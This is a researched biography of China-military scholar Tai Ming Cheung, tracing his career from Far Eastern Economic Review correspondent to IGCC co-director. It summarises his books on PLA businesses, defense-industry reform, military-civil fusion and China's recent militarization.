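# Tai Ming Cheung: from journalist in Asia to head of the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation

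## Reporter and business analyst in Asia, 1988–2002

Tai Ming Cheung is a scholar of China's military, defense industries and technology policy. He is a professor at the University of California San Diego and co-director of the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), according to his current IGCC biography, *Tai Ming Cheung*. IGCC is a research institute that serves all of the university's campuses. He is known for his books on how China develops weapons and advanced technology, including *Fortifying China* (2009) and *Innovate to Dominate* (2022). In *Q&A with IGCC Director Tai Ming Cheung*, Cheung (2020) calls academia his third career, after journalism and business analysis. He pursued the first two in Asia until 2002.

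His subject through all three has been the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party. The PLA includes China's ground, air, naval and strategic missile forces, according to a review in the journal *Pacific Affairs* of *Forging China's Military Might*, a 2014 collection that Cheung edited.

China's defense economy consists of the factories, research institutes, budgets and state bodies that develop and make the PLA's weapons. When Cheung began reporting, it was short of military orders. Poole (1993), in *People's Army sets up shop to pay its way*, a dispatch from Hong Kong for *The Independent*, reported that Chinese defense spending fell by about a quarter in real terms between 1979 and 1989. Arms plants made up for the lost orders with civilian goods, which rose from about 10 percent of their output in 1979 to a claimed 66 percent. Norinco, the big state arms company,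 built two-thirds of China's motorcycles. A third of the military factories still lost money. The worst off were remote inland plants dating from the 1960s, when Mao Zedong's government scattered arms production in case of attack.

Outsiders could not tell the size of all this from the official budget. It was about 37 billion yuan in 1992, but analysts told Poole that the real figure might be two and a half times as large. According to *National Security*, a 1995 report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the official number left out weapons purchases and research. It was just as unclear whether the factories could make what the PLA needed to overcome its "short arms and slow legs" and to take its navy beyond the coast. *Current and Future Challenges Facing Chinese Defence Industries*, a study in *The China Quarterly*, treats this as the basic question.

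From 1988 to 1993, Cheung worked for the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, a weekly news magazine in Hong Kong that covered Asian politics and business. Specialists on the region's armed forces relied on it. For example, *An Arms Race in the South China Sea?* (Schofield, 1994) compared the navies and air forces of the countries that claim the Spratly and Paracel islands. It drew on *Review* articles from 1992 and 1993 to report that Vietnam's frigates were rusting and that most of China's arsenal was obsolete.

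### From Beijing student to defense correspondent

University biographies place Cheung in Hong Kong, China and Japan "from the mid-1980s to 2002", but date his start at the *Review* to 1988. The earlier date most likely includes his student days. UC San Diego School of Global Policy and Strategy's *Tai Ming Cheung* lists a one-year course in Mandarin and international politics at Beijing University (1986), a bachelor's degree in international relations from Sussex University in England (1987) and a one-year postgraduate research course in Chinese politics and foreign policy at Beijing University (1988). If those are the years he finished, he spent two of the three academic years before the *Review* studying in Beijing, with time in England between them. Neither biography lists an earlier employer, and Cheung describes the *Review* as his first job.

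Cheung was already writing about the Chinese military in 1987, the year he received his bachelor's degree. The London journal *Survival* published his 21-page article "Trends in the research of China's military strategy" in its May–June issue that year.

One of his first assignments for the magazine took him to Beijing in the spring of 1989. Students and hunger strikers had occupied Tiananmen Square, workers had joined them, and the protests had spread to hundreds of Chinese cities. In late May the government declared martial law and ordered the military to use deadly force, according to Human Rights Watch's *Q&A* (2014). On June 3 and 4 soldiers opened fire on unarmed civilians. Cheung says in a single sentence that he was in the square when the authorities sent in the troops, but he doesn't give the hour or describe what he saw. In Frontline's interview *Jan Wong*, the reporter for Canada's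 *Globe and Mail* gives a much more detailed account of watching from a room in the Beijing Hotel, above the square, as the army drove the crowds out.

The crackdown also changed what a reporter covering the PLA had to write about. The defense cuts of the 1980s ended, and according to Poole, the budget grew by up to 15 percent a year in real terms over the next three years.

After Beijing, the *Review* made Cheung a China correspondent and a defense correspondent. He gives no dates for either post but says the work involved covering the end of the Cold War in East Asia. That change gave China new likely opponents and a new arms supplier. Chinese planners had long prepared for a massive Soviet land attack. As that danger faded from the mid-1980s, Schofield writes, they turned to "local war", a doctrine of limited conflicts that gave the navy a far larger role, including defending claims around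 islands more than 1,000 kilometers south of the mainland. China had fought Vietnam over some of those islands in 1988. In 1992 it bought 26 advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia.

Library catalogues list some of Cheung's articles for the magazine. *Principle or profits* (Cheung, Awanohara and Vatikiotis, 1992), a two-page article in the issue of December 3, 1992, covered foreigners' mixed reviews of a reform plan, judging by its subtitle. The plan was almost certainly the one for wider voting rights that Hong Kong's governor, Chris Patten, had announced that October, since a Hong Kong university library includes the article in its index of writing about the territory. A month later, *Time to reach out* (Cheung, 1993) covered relations between China and Taiwan, a subject Cheung wrote about again at length after leaving the magazine. He also wrote for specialists. In June 1992 he prepared a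 paper called "Ties of Convenience" for a policy research council in Taipei, and it was cited in the academic literature on Chinese arms sales.

### The study of the Chinese navy

Cheung's most substantial publication as a reporter was *Growth of Chinese Naval Power* (Cheung, 1990), a 68-page study from the Institute of Southeast Asian Studies in Singapore. China's leaders had traditionally given the navy little attention, and Cheung described the older force as little more than a "coastal appendix of the ground forces". Then the Soviet Union built up its Pacific Fleet and acquired bases in Vietnam, which in his words "extended the Sino-Soviet border confrontation into the maritime arena". China's opening to foreign trade also gave the navy sea lanes to guard, in addition to territorial waters and disputed islands. The study describes the new ships, submarines, aircraft and weapons intended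 for these tasks and considers what they would mean for China's neighbors.

In assessing the new ships, Cheung singled out China's failure to produce effective defensive missiles. He concluded that until this changed, its warships would remain "highly vulnerable against more high-tech opponents".

That judgment held up well over the next few years. Schofield quoted it in 1994 and likewise found that most of the surface fleet still lacked modern defenses against aircraft and submarines, and that most naval aircraft could cover ships only as far as the Paracels, well short of the Spratlys. His agreement is slightly weaker support than it seems, because he relied on Cheung for part of the case. He also warned that reliable information on arms purchases in the region was scarce and that what was available was often suspect. Anyone counting Chinese submarines in those years had to guess how many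 could still go to sea.

In a profile of Cheung, The Wire China, a news magazine on the Chinese economy, describes his book on the Chinese military's business ventures, which Oxford University Press published in 2001, as his first. His navy study had come out in Singapore eleven years earlier under his name alone, but its publisher calls it a "paper", and at 68 pages it is about a fifth the length of the Oxford volume. The 2001 work can fairly be called his first full-length book, but it was not his first separate publication on the PLA.

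In 2020, Cheung compared his careers in journalism and academia. He said journalists are drawn to what is happening in a particular day, week or month, and tell a general audience the most important details without too much of the complexity, which he likened to "painting in black and white." Academics, he said, focus on underlying issues and context, and paint in more colors for a more specialized audience. He added that the best people in either field try to balance the two.

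The story on the reform plan fits his description of journalism closely, since it covers a current dispute in two pages for a general reader. The navy study, which he published in the middle of his five years at the magazine, does not fit it at all, and the *Survival* article predates the job. His distinction describes kinds of writing much better than it describes the stages of his life, because he was producing specialist work on the PLA before he became a reporter and continued while he was one. He says in the same interview that academia had always been his long-term passion, and his publications support this.

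### Brokerage and risk consulting

Cheung left the *Review* in 1993 and worked, as he puts it, "for political risk companies and stock brokerages". Political risk firms advise companies on how governments, conflicts and policy changes might affect an investment. The biographies describe him in these years as a political and business risk consultant for a number of companies, but name only PricewaterhouseCoopers.

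*Crisis in the Taiwan Strait* (Lilley and Downs, 1997) described him in an author note as a consultant for an unnamed stock brokerage firm in Hong Kong who was writing a book on the PLA's business activities. By late 2001, according to the author note in *China's Entrepreneurial Army* (Cheung, 2001), he was a consultant in the Tokyo office of PricewaterhouseCoopers Investigations Asia, where he helped companies manage the risks of doing business in the region. PricewaterhouseCoopers was formed by a merger in 1998, so he cannot have joined it under that name before then. Neither note lists the other risk firms he worked for or the date he moved from Hong Kong to Tokyo.

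Cheung says the work taught him to look at events through the ties between power, finance and development, but he does not elaborate. The book he was writing at the brokerage is better evidence of this approach than his remark, because its subject is an army that runs companies, where the three can hardly be separated.

Cheung contributed to the 1997 volume as an analyst working outside both journalism and the university. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organization, had asked eleven specialists to assess the crisis of March 1996, when China fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan's two main ports during the island's first presidential election and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. The editors, former US ambassador to Beijing James Lilley and former Pentagon official Chuck Downs, called Cheung "a noted expert on China's military".

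Cheung's chapter covers the PLA's preparations against Taiwan over the following ten years. He traces the confrontation to a review of relations with Taiwan by military planners and intelligence analysts in the first half of 1994. They concluded that Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, was bent on creating a separate state. China's leaders tried conciliation first, and in January 1995 President Jiang Zemin offered talks on any matter if Taiwan accepted that there was one China. Meanwhile, the leadership told the PLA to prepare quietly in case the offer failed. When Washington let Lee visit Cornell University that year, the generals argued that events had proved them right, and they won approval for missile tests and war games.

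Cheung was cautious about the military balance, writing that the PLA was "presently ill-prepared to storm Taiwan" and that its commanders worried about receiving orders before they were ready. He expected China to apply pressure by other means, such as missile firings, exercises and limited sea and air blockades, while it slowly built the forces for an invasion. The five-year plan then under way was consistent with that buildup. It would cut the PLA from 3 million troops to 2.5 million and spend more on modern weapons, including about 200 Su-27 fighters that China would assemble under a deal with Russia.

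The evidence for this account varies in strength. Cheung cited a public speech by the premier, Li Peng, for the aims of the plan, which readers can check. His source for what the PLA might do next was a Beijing-funded Hong Kong newspaper that quoted an unnamed "authoritative person". He was more guarded about the leadership's reasoning, writing that the basis for the military's hard line "is believed to have come from" the 1994 review, and readers have to trust his judgment on that point.

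Other contributors to the book supported his main military conclusion. Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, argued that China had not built the amphibious and supply forces an invasion would need, and that the 1996 exercises had not been a rehearsal for one. Bates Gill, who studied China's purchases of foreign arms, expected the country's options for the next decade to be limited to low-level harassment and perhaps missile attacks from a distance.

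Cheung's years in Asia ended in 2002, when he was in his late thirties. He says he went back to school at that age for a doctorate in war studies in Britain.

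## The army's businesses, the doctorate and the defense industry

Before Cheung left Asia, he published *China's Entrepreneurial Army*, the 328-page book he had been writing at the brokerage. It came out on November 15, 2001. In it, he describes how the PLA built the largest business empire of any army in the world, with thousands of firms in China and overseas, and how the country's leaders ordered the PLA to give it up.

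The firms in Cheung's book belonged to the PLA itself, both to its headquarters departments in Beijing and to units in the field. They were separate from arms makers such as Norinco, which sold weapons to the army but were not run by it. Cheung devotes a chapter to the "sibling rivalries" between the two groups.

### How the army came to run companies

Army units had run farms and other small ventures to support soldiers and their families since the late 1920s, according to *To Get Rich Is Unprofessional* (Mulvenon, 2003). James Mulvenon, an American specialist on the PLA, published a history of the army's businesses, *Soldiers of Fortune* (2001), in the same year as Cheung's. According to Mulvenon's book, the army's role in business changed in 1978, when the army, under pressure to modernize on a shrinking budget, "reluctantly" agreed to produce for the civilian market. In April 1985 the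 Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, made business official policy.

The PLA cut troops in the 1980s, but Roth's mid-1990s article *Chinese Development and PLA Enterprises* explains that the army had also introduced a retirement system, and pensions used up the savings. Pay was so low that by 1989 enlisted men had no disposable income. The government could not cover the shortfall, so it gave army firms tax breaks and more freedom to decide what to make and where to invest.

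Cheung also gives falling defense spending as the reason the army went into business. That explains the start better than the boom that followed, since the businesses kept growing even when military budgets rose again after 1989. Roth says inflation canceled out the increases, but this is hard to reconcile with Poole's figures, which already allow for inflation. By then the firms also had powerful connections. Roth, drawing on articles Cheung wrote in 1993, reports that the president of Poly Group, the PLA's main arms exporter, was a son-in-law of Deng Xiaoping.

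Nobody knew exactly how many firms there were. Roth repeats analyst Jonathan Pollack's 1992 estimate of more than 10,000 firms with 750,000 employees, and adds that other surveys found twice as many of both. Pollack's estimate left out joint ventures with foreign investors and companies run by officers' relatives. PLA officials complained that firms opened and closed without telling them. The firms ran hotels, hospitals, mines and discos, pirated software and traded currency futures. Officially, their revenue grew by 700 percent between 1985 and 1990, a figure Roth takes from Cheung.

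In a count from the end of the decade, Mulvenon reports that the PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, transferred 2,937 firms to local governments, closed 3,928 and kept 8,000 to 10,000. The total, about 15,000 to 17,000, falls between Pollack's estimate and the doubled one. This is only a rough check, because Mulvenon's total includes the police's firms and comes several years later.

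### Discipline, smuggling and the order of 1998

Many in Beijing feared that business was taking time from training. Cheung reported in 1993 that a naval officer had failed to detect a foreign spy ship in Chinese waters because he was working at his family's business instead of being on duty. This one case doesn't show how common such lapses were. Units also widely ignored orders to pass profits up to the General Logistics Department, which was supposed to redistribute them.

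Some observers went further and predicted a return to the warlordism of 1916 to 1928. Roth thought this unlikely, because army firms earned more than half their income inside China and needed a stable, united country to trade in. The extra money also made a military career more attractive.

Smuggling did the most visible damage. In mid-1998 oil cost 1,500 yuan a ton in China and 900 yuan on the world market, so a smuggler could gain 600 yuan a ton before costs. Smugglers needed protection, which men in uniform could sell them. In Huilai County, on the coast of Guangdong, officers of the People's Armed Police reportedly became the "private bodyguards" of a tobacco smuggler. Two of them reportedly shot and wounded an anti-smuggling officer who tried to intercept the smuggler's ship.

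On July 22, 1998, President Jiang Zemin told the Central Military Commission that the army and the armed police must stop all commercial activity. Mulvenon gives two competing accounts of what prompted him, both with corruption as the cause. In one, Jiang acted in anger after reading a report on six corrupt military and police companies, the worst of which involved oil smuggling that was bankrupting the state oil monopolies. In the other, Premier Zhu Rongji began the confrontation at a closed meeting on July 17 by accusing an army company of avoiding 50 million yuan in taxes on Australian iron ore. The generals were furious, and Jiang stepped in a few days later to support Zhu. The first account is a rumor, and the second comes from unnamed US intelligence sources.

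The order banned only "commerce", meaning business with outside customers, such as hotels and trading companies, but allowed "production", such as the farms that supported the troops. By Mulvenon's figures, the army and police gave up or closed between 41 and 46 percent of their firms. Most of those they kept were small. Some of the transferred firms went to soldiers' relatives, and some officers retired from the military to keep running theirs. The air force kept China United Airlines, and the logistics department kept 56 factories.

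Officers resented the way Beijing enforced the order. For the first time, investigators from outside the military could pursue crimes within it. The *Far Eastern Economic Review*, Cheung's old magazine, reported that officials had a list of 23 company executives, all major generals or higher, who had fled the country. Customs revenue rose by 41 percent in 1999, which is consistent with a fall in smuggling, although civilian smuggling affects that figure too. The PLA continued to sell some services to the public, and the Central Military Commission did not announce an end to this until 2019.

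Cheung had not expected the army to leave business so soon. In 1993 he wrote that the PLA "cannot give up its economic activities", because the government could not supply all the money it needed. The order to give them up came five years later. He was wrong about the big trading companies, but the army kept thousands of small firms, which suggests that he was right about its need for extra money.

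In his 2001 book, Cheung concluded that business had strengthened the army economically and helped it adapt to the market economy, but had also spread the corruption that led to the 1998 order. He used Chinese publications and his own field work. The book has a chapter each on the rewards and the drawbacks, and its last chapter compares the PLA with other armies that went into commerce.

The publisher quotes only praise from reviews in *The China Quarterly*, as publishers usually do, so Mulvenon's work is a better test. It supports Cheung on the role of tight budgets and corruption, but it places the peak of military corruption in the late 1980s and early 1990s, well before the order. If corruption was the reason, the leadership waited several years to act. Cost most likely explains the delay. By 1998, leaving the army in business had also become expensive, because smuggling during the Asian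 financial crisis was depriving the government of customs revenue and hurting the state oil industry.

### The doctorate

Cheung earned his doctorate in the War Studies department of King's College London. The UC San Diego School of Global Policy and Strategy and ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, date the degree to 2007. *Dr. Tai Ming Cheung*, a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, gives 2006. None of the three biographies explains the difference, but he may have passed his examination in one year and received the degree in the next.

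Whichever date is correct, he finished the doctorate while working at UC San Diego, where the university says he arrived in 2004. In early 2005 he was a research fellow at IGCC when he wrote *Chinese Defense Industrial Reform and the Navy* for China Brief, a newsletter of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. He held the same post in July 2007, when he testified to the commission as "Dr. Tai Ming Cheung".

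The biographies do not give the title or subject of his thesis, but it probably overlapped with his next book. A footnote in his testimony, *The Remaking of the Chinese Defense Industry* (Cheung 2007), refers readers to his forthcoming book on the "Remaking of the Chinese Defense Economy", so he was working on the book at about the time he received the degree.

### *Fortifying China*

Cornell University Press published that book under a new title, *Fortifying China* (Cheung, 2009). In it, Cheung turns from the army's own companies to the factories and laboratories that supply the army. He follows these suppliers from the Mao era through their decline under Deng Xiaoping to a revival in the 2000s, and ends by asking whether they can catch up with the world's leading arms producers. He studies them as a "system of innovation", examining the structure and performance of the whole defense economy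 instead of judging it one weapon at a time.

The 2007 testimony contains a ten-page version of the argument, which starts with incentives. Under the planning system that China had copied from the Soviet Union, a single state commission, COSTIND, represented both the arms makers and the army. The army wanted weapons that arrived on time, met its specifications and were worth the price. The arms makers had little reason to provide such weapons, because they faced little competition and could count on the state to cover their losses.

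At the end of the 1990s, by one Chinese estimate, less than 3 percent of the inventions from military research institutes each year went into large-scale production. Cheung blames this mainly on the lack of an effective patent system, which left researchers with little or no reward for getting an invention into use. Secrecy and a shortage of common technical standards made the problem worse. China had issued about 5,700 military standards by the end of 1998, while the US Defense Department had more than 26,000 in force in 2001.

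The 1998 reforms dealt with incentives first. The government split COSTIND in two. Its military half joined a new General Armament Department, which managed weapons programs on behalf of the army as customer. The civilian half kept the old name and made policy for the industry, which lost its monopoly on supplying the PLA. The big arms corporations closed more than 100 firms, and the industry's workforce fell from about 3 million in 1990 to about 2 million by 2005. After nearly a decade of losses, the industry broke even in 2002 and made a record profit of about $2.6 billion in 2006.

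Cheung did not think the corporations had become modern companies. None of the 11 had a board of directors, and he inferred that the state still judged them by output and assets more than by profit.

Foreign technology also played a large part. In the 1990s China mostly bought finished weapons, and Russia accounted for more than 90 percent of the contracts by value, at about $1.2 billion a year. From the middle of the decade, it also obtained licenses to build some foreign aircraft and missiles, which gave its factories production methods at least a generation ahead of their own. Cheung thought joint design offered China the most, but Russia had long been reluctant to agree to it because it feared China would catch up.

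The last part of the argument is about civil-military integration, the sharing of technology, firms and people between civilian industry and arms production. Deng's earlier policy, defense conversion, turned weapons plants to making civilian goods. Cheung called the results haphazard, because the plants largely neglected what the military needed. The new policy was meant to bring civilian technology into weapons. Its central slogan was *yujun yumin*, or "locating military potential in civilian capabilities", and a party meeting endorsed it in 2003.

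Planners wanted a small core of main arms contractors with a large outer ring of suppliers, including private companies in fields such as electronics. They had made little progress by the time Cheung testified. As an example, he cited an exhibition in spring 2004 where nearly 150 firms, many outside the state sector, showed products the military might use. He expected the system to need at least two decades of support from top leaders. Xi Jinping later pursued the same aim under the name military-civil fusion.

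Cheung doubted that China would catch up in every field. The industry was still one to two generations behind the best in many areas, and in the late 1990s its science and technology budget was reportedly only 5 percent of the American one. He thought China would do better to concentrate on a few promising fields, including missiles, space and shipbuilding.

### The case of the navy

Shipbuilding was one of the defense industry's stronger sectors. In 2004 the larger of its two state corporations built nearly 3.6 million tons of ships, 65 percent more than the year before, and the other built 2.14 million tons, up 30 percent. Both sold to commercial customers as well as to the navy.

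The warships were improving too. In his 2005 article for China Brief, Cheung described the new Lanzhou-class destroyer, a possible answer to the lack of defensive missiles he had criticized in 1990. It reportedly carried a long-range air-defense system that drew comparisons with early American Aegis cruisers, and the navy had reportedly received the first ship the previous summer. Engineers appeared to have solved the Song-class submarine's serious design problems, especially in its propulsion, and the yards were completing about one a year.

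But over the same few years, the navy ordered a dozen Kilo-class submarines from Russia, so Chinese yards were evidently not meeting all its needs. Cheung judged most of the new naval equipment to be at least one or two generations behind its Western counterparts. He also estimated that Chinese shipbuilders were 5 to 20 times less efficient and profitable than those in Japan and South Korea.

The tonnage figures make the article's evidence for civil-military integration look stronger than it is. A destroyer displaces only a few thousand tons, so merchant ships must account for nearly all of the growth. The two corporations did well in both markets, but Cheung does not trace any improvement in a warship to skills the yards learned from commercial work. He points to Russian help with one of the harder naval problems, quieting the new nuclear attack submarine.

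### How the argument held up

A journal reviewer called *Fortifying China* "authoritative and timely", and judged Deng's conversion policy a little less harshly than Cheung had in 2007. In the reviewer's view, the policy had "a mixed record, at best", but drew attention to the links between the civilian and defense economies and so prepared the way for the later reforms.

The book's claim of a revival went against an old consensus. Medeiros (2005) notes that Western research since the early 1980s had consistently found China's arms industry full of weaknesses. His study for the US Air Force, RAND's *A New Direction for China's Defense Industry* (2005), challenged that view four years before Cheung's book came out. It found that certain Chinese companies were making increasingly advanced weapons that could matter in a conflict over Taiwan. The study is useful support for Cheung's claim because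 a separate team produced it. *China's Defense Industry on the Path of Reform*, a later report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds less because it refers readers to Cheung's book for a detailed account of part of the reforms.

Cheung soon became more optimistic. In *The Current State of Defense Innovation in China and Future Prospects* (2014), he wrote that all six sectors of the industry were "flourishing", judging by their weapons, profits and patents. The first causes he listed were support from the leadership, generous state funding and pent-up demand. Because the money and orders arrived at about the same time as the reforms, it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from competition and civilian technology and how much from a bigger budget.

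## The research program on Chinese technology and security

Cheung's research became much larger soon after *Fortifying China* came out. In December 2008 the US Defense Department chose a UC San Diego project on Chinese technology and national security as one of the first seven winners of the Minerva Initiative, its program for social science research at universities. The Pentagon picked the seven from 211 proposals and promised them up to $50 million in total, according to *A Closer Look at the Pentagon's 'Minerva Initiative'* (2008). The project became the core of the Study of Innovation and Technology in China (SITC), which Cheung leads at IGCC. Over the next decade and a half, he widened his subject from arms factories to how the whole Chinese state organizes technology.

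### The Minerva money

The award was large for social science. *State Dept Enlists UCSD Profs for Terror Study* (2009), an article in the student newspaper, the UCSD Guardian, put it at $10 million over five years. That is $2 million a year, compared with the $1 million to $1.5 million a year described as typical in the call for proposals that the American Historical Association circulated. The final sum may have differed, since Defense Industry Daily noted that the awards still depended on negotiations with the Pentagon's research offices.

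The Minerva Research Initiative's list of winners names Susan Shirk, then IGCC's director, as the project's principal investigator, the scholar responsible for the grant. The student newspaper reported that she and Cheung would lead the work together, with Stanford's Hoover Institution and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute as partners. Cheung had taken charge by the time the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published his biography, probably before he became IGCC's director, since it gives his post as associate research scientist. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020) lists him as principal investigator of both this project and a second one, on China's efforts to become a world leader in defense technology. The second grant was awarded in 2015, the year the first project was due to close, and kept the research going.

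Minerva divided academics. Some saw Pentagon funding as a problem for academic freedom, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Defense, higher ed. grow closer with controversial initiative*. They had some grounds for concern, because the Pentagon itself chose the research topics for 2009, and the first on its list was the Chinese military and its technology. A Social Science Research Council essay described a plan to harness university expertise to national security projects. Robert Gates, the defense secretary and a former university president, presented Minerva as a way to repair the rift between the military and academia.

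In February 2009, Cheung defended his project as long-term basic research for the public's benefit. "I doubt if there's any immediate policy implications," he told the UCSD Guardian. He expected the main results to be new knowledge and a new generation of specialists.

Cheung's reply to the newspaper was wrong about the policy implications, and critics who expected the research to serve the military were closer to the truth. In IGCC's *2014 Year in Review* (2014), Cheung, by then the institute's director, praised the project's "research and policy impact" within the Defense Department. That year its researchers briefed senior leaders at US Pacific Command, the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy. This doesn't show that the Pentagon influenced their findings. Nor did the money draw Cheung to the subject, as he had been writing about the Chinese military since 1987.

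Cheung also received State Department funding from December 2021 to June 2025 for a program on Chinese technology and industrial policy that he led with Barry Naughton, a UC San Diego economist, according to IGCC's *China Science, Technology, Innovation, and Industrial Ecosystems*.

The Department of Defense made deep cuts to Minerva in 2025. Its list dated March 24 marks dozens of Minerva awards for termination, on subjects including climate change, online disinformation and China's political influence along the Belt and Road, its network of overseas infrastructure projects (Department of Defense, 2025). Two of the awards were at UC San Diego, including one of about $1 million on deterrence. Neither title matches Cheung's awards, the first of which had ended about a decade earlier.

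### Training researchers and meeting Chinese counterparts

Besides publishing research, SITC held an annual summer course on China's national security and technology. The fifth, in August 2014, had 24 participants from government, universities and industry. A conference on the scientists, engineers and managers in China's defense industry followed. The project also built a database for tracing links within the Chinese system and compared China's approach with those of other countries, both leading powers and latecomers.

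The research also covered trade and espionage. In 2013 Cheung and Bates Gill, who had also contributed to the 1997 book on the Taiwan crisis, published an article on how countries balance trade with China against the risk of handing it sensitive technology. Companion articles dealt with Europe, Japan and Israel. Cheung was also one of three editors of *China and Cybersecurity*, a book that grew out of conferences with the US Naval War College and included Chinese contributors.

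For several years SITC worked directly with the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development. Their joint dialogue on how each country makes science policy produced fourteen briefs in December 2013, according to IGCC's *2013 Year in Review*. In October 2014 the two institutions met in Beijing for two days to compare how their governments divide their science budgets.

IGCC also had contact with Chinese military researchers through a separate project on supercomputers, funded by the University of California. IGCC ran the project with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Project researchers attended a forum in Changsha organized by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and in 2014 visitors from that university briefed IGCC.

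The program that began in 2021 had different partners. IGCC names a European institute, an American research firm and organizations in Latin America, Africa and South Asia, but no institution in China. It describes policymaking in Beijing as "increasingly opaque". Worsening relations probably explain much of the change, though a program paid for by the State Department would have had trouble finding a Chinese partner anyway.

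### From copying to original design

SITC's workshops led to Cheung's 2014 collection, *Forging China's Military Might*. Its subtitle describes "a new framework" for assessing science, technology and innovation. The usual way to judge an arms industry is to compare its weapons with the best in the world. SITC's researchers also wanted to know how a country got its designs, because copying a design well takes different skills from creating one.

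Cheung applied the project's framework to China in *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise* (Cheung, 2018). The framework's scale begins with imitation, which becomes "advanced" when engineers improve on what they copy. Riskier kinds of innovation rank above imitation. Component innovation puts new parts into a familiar design, architectural innovation combines parts in a new way, and disruptive innovation changes the field. Cheung placed most Chinese work of the late 2010s in the imitation range. His example of advanced imitation is the defense industry's long practice of slightly improving Soviet-derived weapons.

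In a later report, Cheung writes that most Chinese science and technology under Mao relied on imitation, including taking foreign equipment apart to copy it. He writes that the teams building nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, which produced few weapons, mainly pursued original innovation because they could not get foreign technology.

The 2018 brief also explains what moves a country along the scale. Cheung sorts the causes into five groups:

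- **Catalytic factors** come from outside the industry: threats, support from top leaders and major shifts in technology.
- **Input factors** include money, skilled people, foreign technology and civilian technology.
- **Process factors** include planning and the way the military buys weapons.
- **Institutional factors** include the arms corporations, regulation and incentives.
- **Output factors** include production capacity, maintenance and demand from the military.

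Cheung considers the catalytic factors decisive, arguing that without outside pressure the arms industry would have kept its old habits. The main shocks were the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War, tension over Taiwan from the mid-1990s and the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After each, Chinese leaders saw a greater threat and demanded more from the industry.

The brief names more than twenty factors. The framework is useful as a checklist, but it is a weak test because so many factors can explain almost any result afterward. Its more useful finding is that copying and original design need different kinds of support. Copying is relatively cheap and safe because someone else has already shown that the design works, so a country can do well with good engineers and access to foreign technology. Original design needs an advanced research system, highly skilled people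 and a well-managed, closely integrated process for acquiring weapons. By this reasoning, China's success at catching up is poor evidence that it will soon take the lead.

Military-civil fusion, Xi Jinping's version of civil-military integration, was one of the inputs. Xi made it a national strategy in March 2015 and became chairman of a new commission to carry it out in January 2017. Cheung saw a much stronger push from China's leaders than before, but in 2018 the defense economy was still largely separate from the civilian one.

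### The techno-security state

In *Innovate to Dominate* (2022), Cheung examines the Chinese state as a whole. He calls it a "techno-security state", meaning one that organizes technological development around national security. Besides running arms factories, such a state directs research, industrial policy and private companies toward the technologies its leaders consider vital to the country's safety.

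The chapter *China's Effective Model of Technological Advancement* (Cheung, 2022) describes how this state carries out its largest projects. The state relies on authoritarian leadership, the power to mobilize people and resources, an apparatus for absorbing foreign technology and developing domestic technology, and discipline in choosing projects. Cheung calls this combination the Selective Authoritarian Mobilization and Innovation model, or SAMI. In China people know it as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", after the nuclear, missile and satellite programs of the Mao era.

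Cheung also compared China with the United States in two works with Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research organization in Washington where Cheung has held a fellowship. They edited *The Gathering Pacific Storm* (2018), a book on the emerging contest between the two countries in defense technology and industry. *The Decisive Decade* (2023) covers that contest through the 2020s and beyond.

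### Preparing for war

By 2025 Cheung thought China was not only strengthening its technology but also preparing the whole country for a possible war. In *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025), a policy brief published in May, he calls this militarization and describes it as a return to an older pattern. China was on a war footing from 1949 until the early 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping's government cut the military to free up money for growth. Those cuts pushed the army into business.

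One sign of the reversal was a May 2023 speech in which Xi told national security officials to adhere to "extreme thinking". Xi did not explain the phrase, but Chinese analysts connect it with preparing for war. Cheung writes that the bureaucracy understood the instruction, citing an order from 14 ministries in December 2024 to prepare emergency communications for "extreme circumstances". This is weak evidence, because a government would want the same equipment for an earthquake. Cheung himself later reported that Xi stopped using the phrase after the fall of 2023.

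The personnel evidence is firmer. After the 2022 party congress, four of the 24 members of the Politburo, one of the party's top bodies, had close ties to the defense industry, the industry's largest share ever. Cheung calls this nearly 20 percent, though four of 24 is 17 percent. Seven of the 34 provincial-level governments also had a party secretary or governor with a defense industry background.

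Cheung sees signs that much of the arms industry is working at a wartime pace. For example, outside estimates put China's nuclear arsenal at about 180 warheads when Xi took power and more than 600 in 2024, an average increase of about 35 a year. The Pentagon forecasts more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require nearly twice that rate.

A new policy, which Cheung calls national strategic integration, guides these preparations. It goes further than military-civil fusion by trying to pool the most important civilian and military resources, including industry, technology, infrastructure and stockpiles. Xi first spoke about it publicly in 2023. Cheung describes it as "a black box", so his judgment that it is bigger and bolder than the earlier policy rests mostly on official descriptions of its aims.

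In 1997, Cheung thought the PLA was not ready to invade Taiwan. In *China is Militarizing* (Cheung, 2025), a short article based on the brief, he notes that outside analysts now treat 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary, as its deadline for being able to win a war over the island. Chinese leaders moved some of the military's modernization goals up from 2035 to 2027 but have kept the details vague.

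In the article, Cheung considers whether all this makes war more likely. He separates militarization, which is preparation for war, from militarism, the belief that war is normal or even desirable, and expects militarism to matter more. A government that fears attack may prepare for war without wanting one. He thinks China learned to prepare in advance from the example of Russia, which had to put its economy on a war footing after it had invaded Ukraine.

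He believes militarism is taking hold in China too, pointing to its aggressive conduct in disputed waters and the increasingly prominent military themes in its blockbuster films. Neither is much evidence of what Xi and his advisers believe. The brief also cites comparative studies in which militarized states go to war more often than civilian regimes. These findings may not apply well to China, where Cheung himself finds that Xi has tightened civilian control over the generals and removed hundreds of them.

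### The 2025 account of China's model

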